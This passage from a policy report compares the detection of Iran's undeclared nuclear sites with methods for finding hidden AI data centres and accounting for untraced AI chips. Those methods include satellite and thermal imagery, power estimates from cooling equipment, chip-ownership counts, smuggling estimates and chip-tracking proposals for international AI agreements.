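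Iran was also restricting inspectors well before anyone bombed its enrichment plants. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed the IAEA's extra monitoring equipment in June 2022, and its undeclared work at places like Varamin is two decades older than the strikes. The attacks can't explain that behaviour, but they do help explain why, after June 2025, Iran let inspectors into most of its undamaged sites for several months while it kept them away from the damaged plants, the Isfahan plant and the uranium. A government keeping open the option of building a bomb could also have acted this way, and without inspections there is little evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

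In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in gradual steps. The most important step is an account of where the uranium is, which would also be the most useful step to an attacker.

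## Finding AI data centres from satellite images and public records

A large AI data centre is easier to see than a tunnel. It consists of one or more buildings full of specialised chips for training and running AI models. Nearly all the electricity those chips use turns into heat, which the owner has to release outdoors, and researchers can estimate a site's computing capacity from photographs of its cooling equipment. But they have mostly studied sites whose owners had announced them, so the same methods would work at best as well on a site whose owner was trying to hide it.

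Researchers describe a site by the power its equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW), and by its computing capacity, in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak performance).

### What shows from outside

The main halls of a data centre are large buildings with flat, pale roofs, like many warehouses, but the equipment around them differs. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that staff look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation in the same place. A warehouse of similar size usually has only trucks and loading areas around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

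Cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, have a few very large fans. Air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with many small fans in a grid, though some chillers are indoors. Backup generators, usually diesel, are plain boxes in rows along the side of a hall. Substations in the United States are normally open grey lots with transformers and thin steel frames. In China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) they may be inside buildings, so an analyst who learned from American examples could miss them. A substation beside a hall may also serve a neighbour.

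Analysts need images with pixels covering 50 centimetres or less to pick out this equipment, and about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a chiller. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are good enough to show cleared land and new buildings.

Builders clear the site, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. Because this order is regular, analysts can forecast when a building will open. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in northern China where one building had all its chillers and lacked only its roof. Judging by how long earlier buildings took, Epoch expected it to be running by the end of 2026. Before the roof goes on, a hall's foundations may also show where the rows of computers will go, so the most useful image may be one taken at that stage, as at Natanz in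 September 2002.

Infrared cameras can help show whether a finished site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day, because the chips inside run constantly. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a large site in Rockdale, Texas, whose owner mines bitcoin. SatVu says the image shows heat from the site's cooling systems and substations. Such heat is evidence that a site is using a lot of power, but not that its computers are running AI. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

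### From fans to chips

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or somebody else's database. Its staff then buy images of the site and search for permits. Data centres in the United States normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators. The applications often list the number and size of the generators, and some include blueprints.

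These documents may be missing or out of date, which is why the cooling equipment matters so much. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team often has little direct information about power, and that once it has estimated the power it can work out the computing capacity and the cost. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, the team derived a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

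$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

IT power is the power available to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works. One of its buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the building states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

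$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 211.7 \text{ MW}$$

which is within one percent of the estimate from the photograph. Epoch assumes that a Google site's total power is at most 1.2 times its IT power, and that the cooling capacity falls somewhere between the two. The computers in this building could therefore draw between 175 and 210 MW.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 MW of IT power for the whole site. Epoch divides this by 1.74, its standard allowance for memory, networking and other server parts in Google's hardware, which leaves about 136 MW for the AI chips. Epoch infers which chips these are from its estimates of what each company owned at the time, and assumes a mix of four types of Google's own chips. This gives 199,000 H100-equivalents, at about 680 watts each. A real H100 is designed to draw 700 watts, so the assumed mix is roughly as efficient as the H100.

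Assumptions about which chips a site holds can greatly change the estimate of its computing power. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* bases its estimate for a Chinese site on satellite images, the cooling model and chip efficiency, without using permits. It gives 169 MW of IT power but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch assumes that the building holds H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China. With Omaha's mix of chips, the same power would support about 142,000 H100-equivalents. The cooling equipment would look the same in either case, so analysts need other sources to identify the chips.

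The power estimates are better, though they also have wide margins. According to product specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be twice or half what Epoch AI's model predicts. But the model's estimates matched almost perfectly in the two cases where Epoch knew the true capacity. Elsewhere they were between 77 and 118 percent of reference values, such as figures calculated from known chip counts. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the team had used the reference data to adjust it. Epoch says, more cautiously, that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

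Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the team mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated power use at 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the error because a building of that size could not plausibly use so much power. Using several independent sources reduces this risk. For the OpenAI data centre in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

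### How much of the world's AI compute Epoch has found

Epoch AI launched its Frontier Data Centers database in November 2025 with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). These sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the roughly 15 million that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites by August 2026, and the database has since grown to 96, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

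The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how many chips exist or how many are in use. Epoch takes the total from its own estimates of chip sales.

The 46 percent is not a detection rate, because Epoch did not search the whole world. It gives priority to the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. A more thorough effort would surely find more. But most of the sites in the database were never hard to find, so we can infer little from the figure about how many hidden ones the same effort would find.

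Some gaps would remain even with more staff. Epoch expects to miss obscure sites that no news story or database mentions, and it warns that data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of the total. Many local governments do not put permits online. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Even where the power estimate is good, Epoch often does not know who is using the computers, because AI companies rent capacity under contracts that are often secret. An agreement limiting what a particular company could train would depend on that information.

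### The steel at Ajman

Satellite images work well for checking an owner's claims about a known site. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the UAE, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's later statements with satellite images. The first announcement was accurate, as a Sentinel-2 image from the day before it shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground inside.

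On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large areas of bare earth, and images from late May and June show workers still adding to the foundations. In late August the steel frame was only nearing completion, and part of the eastern end still had no frame. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the federation's analyst acknowledges, but under the ordinary meaning of the words the statement was at least about four months early.

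Khazna also said at first that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said the first phase would be operational in December 2026. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so the original date was ambitious even without images to check it against.

Khazna had overstated its progress, whereas Iran had concealed its work at Natanz. The company had nothing to gain from hiding the building, and had published its size, purpose and approximate schedule. The analyst knew where to look and which claims to test.

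### The turbines at Memphis

The case of Colossus, the data centre Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, is closer to a denial. The site was famous, but there was a dispute about the gas turbines xAI had installed there to generate electricity.

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), an advocacy group, arranged for a pilot from the organisation SouthWings to fly over the site. Photographs from the flight, which SELC released in April 2025, show 35 turbines. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, this was more than twice the number previously disclosed.

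Days later the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said xAI had told him that it was operating only 15 of the turbines. Ordinary photographs do not show whether a turbine is running, but on 24 April the group sent up a thermal camera. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat.

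This is strong evidence that the machines were not in storage. It is slightly weaker evidence against the mayor's exact claim, because the flight recorded one occasion, and xAI could have run more turbines that day than it normally did. But if xAI usually ran 15 turbines, the flight would have had to coincide with a day when it ran more than twice as many. The claim reached the public through the mayor, so an outsider can't tell whether xAI misinformed him or he misunderstood.

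Whether the turbines were legal depended on the permits, which the pictures could not show. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, reported that xAI had permission for 15 turbines. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation, which threatened to sue, said that xAI had installed them without any permits, and SELC agreed. The Federation of American Scientists writes that in 2024 xAI "was offered permits" for 15 temporary turbines, and that the 35 were a clear violation. On either account, 35 was too many. As with the halls at Natanz, observers needed to know the rules to tell whether what they saw was a violation.

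According to the federation, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines after the complaints. In July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from 19 October shows 12. The federation's analyst treats this as evidence that satellite images can help hold a company to its obligations. SELC attorney Patrick Anderson says in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* that the group had hoped the health department would step in, but it never did.

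A similar dispute followed across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI put turbines for its second Memphis data centre. The news organisation Floodlight filmed them with a thermal drone. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds Floodlight, says the footage showed more than a dozen turbines running without permits, and that state regulators had not enforced a federal ruling that required permits in advance. The thermal evidence was good, but it did not lead the state to act. The NAACP later sued over 27 turbines, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*.

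The federation's analyst also used Colossus to test how well power can be estimated from images. The local utility had said in 2024 that a planned substation would supply 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it would supply about 150 MW, which matches the utility's announcement. Epoch's cooling model gave a much wider range for the site, from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

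### Searching without an address

The analysts started with an address for both Ajman and Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists does not think satellite images are well suited to finding data centres from scratch. A picture of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows some white storage units and two fenced construction yards, which nobody could have recognised as signs of a coming data centre.

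Epoch AI has found some sites by searching satellite images. It read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, looked through images of the county, and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio. But in both cases a tip had narrowed the search to a small area, and Amazon had not tried to disguise its usual design.

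Searching a whole country is much harder. Commercial satellite images cost at least about 15 dollars per square kilometre, so covering a country the size of the United States once would cost at least about 150 million dollars. Free images could narrow the search to places with new construction, but people or software would still have to examine all of the free images.

In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote a program to recognise data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program recognised every data centre in his sample above 10 MW but missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). His notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

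Four sites are too few to say much about small data centres. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss all four one time in 16. The program's lower size limit could be anywhere between 3.2 MW and 10 MW, because the largest site it missed had 3.2 MW and the sample had no sites between those sizes.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were in the sample, or how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. False alarms matter because inspectors might be searching a million buildings for a single hidden site. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, that search would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

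*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a later test that does count false alarms, gives less encouraging results. It measures how well existing image models sort satellite pictures into ten classes of infrastructure. Its F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real data centres that a model finds with the share of its identifications that are right. The best model scored 0.51 on data centres, compared with 0.29 for a baseline that used random features. A model would score 0.5 if it found half the data centres and half of its identifications were wrong. The researchers trained only a simple final step on top of each model, so a model fully retrained for this task would probably do better. However, a real search would probably be harder than the test, which had only ten classes, because nearly every building in a real search is something other than a data centre.

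### How small a data centre can be and still stand out

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory asked how small a data centre must be before detection fails. This matters because an AI agreement would have to limit unmonitored computing, and they expect that limit to fall as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing. Their estimates in the table are for sites that nobody is trying to hide, and assume about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

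| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large installations | Reliable by satellite |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Infeasible from images |

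The argument for 10,000 depends on the cooling being unusually large for the building. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of tall towers beside it is odd. But 3 percent of a million small buildings is still 30,000, so an analyst would have to judge the size of the towers as well as spot them.

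At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre no longer needs cooling towers, and its chillers look like those on a supermarket. At 100, its cooling equipment is of a type found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, and a utility can notice a steady 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines have the same pattern. A steady 0.1 MW could belong to any of a very large number of businesses.

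Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis. They cite Clymer's results for the satellite limit, which have the weaknesses already described. Their point that cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW gives some independent support. They think the analysis shows that detection is possible at 10,000, but not that smaller sites are undetectable. More effort might find them, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

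The figure will also rise as chips improve, because satellite images show cooling equipment, which depends on a site's power use, not its computing capacity. Epoch AI expects Omaha to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in 2028, more than four times its present capacity on less than twice the power. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. If satellites can reliably find only sites above 10 MW, the largest data centre that could escape notice would have more than twice the computing capacity given by Koopmanschap and Barten.

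All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If owners deliberately conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that some with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden, though they think it would be difficult to hide one at the upper end. They say that concealment has not been studied enough and that their estimates for it are very uncertain. Amazon's standard buildings lack visible fans even though Amazon was not trying to hide anything. An owner can keep a site out of the utility's records by generating its own power, as xAI partly did at Memphis, but gas turbines give off heat and are visible from the air.

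An owner could also build underground. Sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans through the soil, but only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are not useful for searching a country. Vibration damping might defeat them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

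## Tracing AI chips and accounting for the missing ones

A data centre can be built almost anywhere, but its chips come from very few places. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the calculating. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside it. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the two, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that having so few suppliers makes it feasible to monitor production and, in the worst case, to stop it.

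AI chips are easier to track by counting high-bandwidth memory and packaging than by counting logic. Epoch AI estimates that four designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's supply of memory of this kind and of packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. An extra order for high-bandwidth memory would therefore stand out more than one for logic, which could go unnoticed among the much larger orders for phones and other products.

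### The count

Koopmanschap and Barten took Epoch's estimates of how many AI chips the world had produced and who owned them:

| Owner | Chips (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Others, known and unknown | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

The last two groups make up the 4.5 million chips that Epoch had not traced to a company.

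These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips would be smaller, since newer chips do more work than an H100.

"Traced" also means estimated here, because nobody followed individual chips. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker sold, mainly from its revenue and average prices, and divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has said about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Epoch splits that half using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending figures. By Epoch AI's estimate, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent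 of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million of the 20.2 million. Adding about 550,000 for xAI and 850,000 for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, gives 15.7 million.

The estimate for CoreWeave is one of the better ones. In 2024 the company added 197,000 chips and 290 MW of power, or 1,472 watts per chip. In 2025 it disclosed its power but not its chip count, so Epoch used the power figure to estimate that about 781,000 H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of the year. As a check, Epoch applied the ratio of chips to power at OpenAI's Abilene site and got 734,000, 6 percent fewer.

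Estimates of the larger holdings are less certain. Epoch's range for the chips Google designs itself is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The 1.4 million difference is more than the number of chips Koopmanschap and Barten consider missing worldwide.

### What a million missing chips could mean

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because many of the other owners are ordinary businesses, including dozens of smaller cloud companies and projects promoted by governments in countries such as France and Canada. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents.

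They treat the million missing H100-equivalents as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, because a secret site can't hold more chips than are missing. The bound is loose, since it allows for a cluster with nearly twice the computing power xAI owned at the end of 2025.

It also doesn't show where the missing chips are. They could all be in one complex drawing about a gigawatt, which would be very hard to hide, or spread across 200 buildings with 5,000 chips each, which would be too small for satellites to pick out reliably. Some may be in warehouses, and others may have been scrapped, because a count of all chips ever sold includes those that have since failed.

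The bound covers only chips without a known owner, but known owners can hide chips too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns computing capacity, but not where it is or who uses it. A company or government could move chips from a known data centre to a secret one without changing any number in the table. Epoch attributes 1.12 million chips to China and doesn't say which buildings they are in. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would worry about all the other's chips that its inspectors hadn't seen.

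### How the numbers have moved

The count is changing quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and by April Epoch's figure was about 20 million. On 15 April Epoch corrected its failure to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" group, which had inflated both that group and the total by around a million. That error was about as large as the whole stock of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as missing. They do not say which version of the data they used, but if it was the earlier one, their "other" group should be about 2.4 million instead of 3.36 million.

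New chips also keep arriving. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If the world's total has grown at the same rate as quarterly sales, it reached roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by autumn 2026. If the untraced share stayed the same, a bound of one million at the end of 2025 would have become two million.

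Epoch now also estimates where chips go, using customs records and figures for domestic production. Since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The earlier estimate, which assigned capacity by owner and excluded smuggled chips, gave Chinese companies just over 5 percent. Because the methods differ, the two figures don't show that China's share doubled within a year.

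### The case for following chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should follow chips from the factory instead of hoping to find secret data centres. Their main reason is that developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. If a prohibited training run needed 100,000 H100s, a state could spread them over 20 sites with 5,000 each. A government could afford this even if it made the run 30 percent more expensive. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and the world already has around 500 data centres with more than 10 MW.

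This depends on how well such training works. Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centres, but over its own fast connections. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could manage with slower links at an acceptable cost, though they say the field's future is unclear. If the cost were very high, a violator would still need large buildings, and satellite images would be more useful.

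They also point out that an inspector who enters a data centre is there to look for AI chips anyway. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity went to other kinds of computing. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, while inspecting every medium-sized data centre would mean visiting hundreds or thousands of buildings. Most of those buildings would contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks.

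Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. They could also locate a chip by sending it signals from several servers around the world and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, but if somebody extracts the key, another device can reply from the declared site while the chip is somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think this method probably needs chips with better security than today's.

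They would still watch for new data centres, and they think this may be enough when the owner is a company subject to domestic law. They consider tracing the chips more reliable against a government determined to cheat.

### Chips already sold

Tracking that starts at the factory doesn't cover chips that left it years ago. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes into a monitored building, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. But that search would have to cover all the chips in the table.

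*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments might trace AI chips and account for missing ones. Owners would have to report any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a monitored building. Governments would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server companies such as Dell and Supermicro, and compare them with the owners' reports. Inspectors from other countries would check samples of these records and visit suspicious sites. Governments could also buy chips back, including broken ones that someone might otherwise repair and use in secret.

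Sales records are a good starting point, just as purchasing data helped American analysts suspect a centrifuge plant at Natanz. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified government project bought its chips through channels that leave records. However, a record of the first sale doesn't show who has the chip after two resales. Firmware updates could add location tracking to chips already in use, but an owner who wants to hide chips could decline to install the updates.

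As new chips are made, the old ones will become a smaller share of the world's total but more useful to whoever has them. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability each year to about a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken just over 1,000 in 2024. An agreement that restricted AI research might slow this down, but a hidden stock of 50,000 chips would still be a bigger problem after five years than on the first day.

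### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, so the amount of smuggling gives some idea of how well chips can be controlled after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. That may be more than the 400,000 that Epoch thinks Chinese customers have bought officially since 2022. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s were smuggled.

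Most of these chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. Nvidia often delivers to an assembler, which builds the chips into servers and sells them on, so the number of companies to watch grows quickly after the chips leave the factory.

In 2026 the US Department of Justice indicted several employees of Supermicro, one of the largest assemblers. According to Epoch, the indictment accuses them of shipping Nvidia servers worth at least $500 million, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion, to China. At about $31,000 per H100, that would buy 16,000 to 80,000 chips. The higher figure would make this one of the largest known diversions, but it is only 5 to 27 percent of what Epoch thinks smugglers moved in two years. If Epoch is roughly right, most of the smuggling happened outside this case.

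Epoch also mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that the rest may have gone to China. A tracking system should look for gaps like this, but they can have an innocent explanation. Chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation, and Epoch estimates that CoreWeave had tens of thousands waiting for power at the end of 2025. To tell a delay from a diversion, an inspector would need Megaspeed's orders, a count of the chips in its buildings, and a second count a few months later.

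Smuggling makes the bound of a million less reliable, because the top of Epoch's range for smuggled chips is above it. Smuggled chips may make up between a tenth and half of Koopmanschap and Barten's "other" group. Epoch also assumes that none of them came from sales that Nvidia attributes to its largest customers. If some did, some of the 15.7 million "traced" chips are also in China.

Whether smuggling counts against Scher and Thiergart's proposal is less clear, because nobody was tracking these chips individually. An export ban limits where a seller can send a chip, while a tracking system would require the buyer to keep showing where it is. But a tracking system would face the same assemblers, resellers and false paperwork, and people would have a strong reason to cheat. Epoch cites reports that black-market chip sales in China exceeded a billion dollars in one quarter of 2025, after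 the United States stopped legal sales of Nvidia's H20 there.

### A state that makes its own chips

Counting chips at the factory works best when the factory is outside the country being monitored. China increasingly makes its own AI chips, and by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power there, at least on paper. If Chinese customers bought 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia, then about 700,000 of the 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China came from other makers, mostly Huawei.

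Outsiders have less to check these numbers against. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese computing systems as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's infrastructure is opaque. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates how much computing Chinese users need, which comes to a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.8 million if only a fifth of the capacity is in use at any time. Epoch's official count plus its smuggling estimate gives 1.4 to 2.7 million, which falls within ChinaTalk's range, but that range is so wide that the total could be off by a million and still fit.

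Huawei's output is still modest. Epoch estimates that the company's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that a factory for advanced AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and that a hidden data centre will remain easier to build than a hidden factory.

However, a government could hide chips without a secret factory by understating what a known one produces. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor, and China would have to accept this for its own plants. Inspectors inside the factories could then count each new chip. To account for the chips that Huawei had already made, they would have to compare the company's records with what they found in data centres.

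## What carries over from centrifuge plants to hidden compute

The table lists eight Iranian sites that outsiders identified. "Decisive evidence" means whatever made it hard to doubt what a site was for. The delay runs from the start of the activity to the year outsiders named it to Iran or the public. The table leaves out the Isfahan plant and the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain because nobody outside Iran has established what is in them.

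| Site | First sign | Decisive evidence | Who held it | Years until disclosure | Operating at disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Satellite images and purchasing data | The images and data, read together | US agencies | 2 | No, under construction |
| Lashkar Ab'ad | Exiles' claim | Iran's admission, after questions about imports | IAEA | 3 | No, experiments had ended |
| Kalaye Electric | Probably the exiles' claim | Missing uranium gas, experts' judgement and uranium particles | IAEA | 4 | No, work had moved to Natanz |
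| Fordow | Satellite images and undisclosed intelligence | Information on the plant's design | US, British and French agencies | 7 | No, it had no centrifuges yet |
| Turquzabad | Israeli intelligence | Uranium particles | IAEA | 9 | A store that Iran was emptying |
| Marivan | Reports of one explosive test | Documents, very probably from the seized archive | Israel, then the IAEA | 16 | No, the tests were in 2003 |
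| Lavizan-Shian | Exiles' claim | Documents, very probably from the seized archive | Israel, then the IAEA | 17 | No, Iran had razed it |
| Varamin | Probably the seized archive | Documents and uranium particles | Israel, then the IAEA | 20 | No, Iran had demolished most of it |

The exiles probably supplied the first sign in three of these cases, though their later claims were much less reliable. Routine inspections of declared sites did not supply the first sign in any of them.

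Both large enrichment plants came to light while Iran was still building them, and most of the smaller sites only after Iran had stopped using them. Outsiders are not publicly known to have caught Iran while it was enriching uranium at a secret site. This is probably because a big plant takes years to build and somebody notices the digging, whereas a small site attracts little attention until a document or some residue turns up. Investigators might not get either chance with a secret data centre, since builders can finish one quickly and its computers leave no residue.

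### Finding a site and confirming it

Outsiders learned where to look from informants, stolen documents, and government satellite images combined with other intelligence. Uranium particles and commercial satellite images only confirmed suspicions about places that somebody had already named. Inspectors visited last and learned what the other evidence could not show, such as how many centrifuges Iran had installed.

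Baker describes the same sequence in nuclear inspections generally. National intelligence agencies pass on tips, the IAEA adds its own limited information, and inspectors then investigate the suspect site. He also reports that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. His record would not include a diversion that nobody noticed. Still, it suggests that inspections of declared sites work well enough to push a state determined to cheat towards undeclared ones. Monitoring declared data centres well under an AI agreement would probably have the same effect.

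For AI, chip sales records would serve the same purpose as purchasing data did at Natanz. Satellite images might be more useful than they were in Iran, because large cooling units beside a hall at least show that something inside uses a lot of power, while a heap of rock outside a tunnel is not evidence of centrifuges.

### A Fordow-sized plant and a 100,000-chip cluster

Centrifuges use surprisingly little electricity. The World Nuclear Association gives about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU for modern centrifuge plants. At that rate, a plant with Fordow's 3,000 machines, each performing 1 SWU a year, would draw on average

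$$\frac{3{,}000\ \text{SWU} \times 50\ \text{kWh per SWU}}{8{,}760\ \text{hours}} \approx 17\ \text{kW}$$

Iran's first-generation machines were probably less efficient, and a plant also needs ventilation, cooling and lighting. But even at ten times the rate, Fordow would have drawn only about 170 kilowatts, enough to run fewer than 150 H100s.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 MW, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate about 150 MW. They consider the seabed a comparatively unlikely place to hide such a cluster, but do not rule it out.

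| Feature | Fordow-sized plant | 100,000-H100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 17 to 170 kW | About 130 to 150 MW |
| Floor area of the halls | About 3,000 square metres | About 20,000 square metres |
| Building time | About 4 years from 2007, after earlier digging | Usually 18 to 30 months |
| Specialised parts | 3,000 centrifuges, based on smuggled designs and parts | 100,000 chips from a handful of makers |
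| Staff | No public figure | Hundreds to develop a model, plus builders and technicians |
| Lasting traces | Uranium particles, for 16 years or more | Sales records, and any power and cooling equipment left behind |

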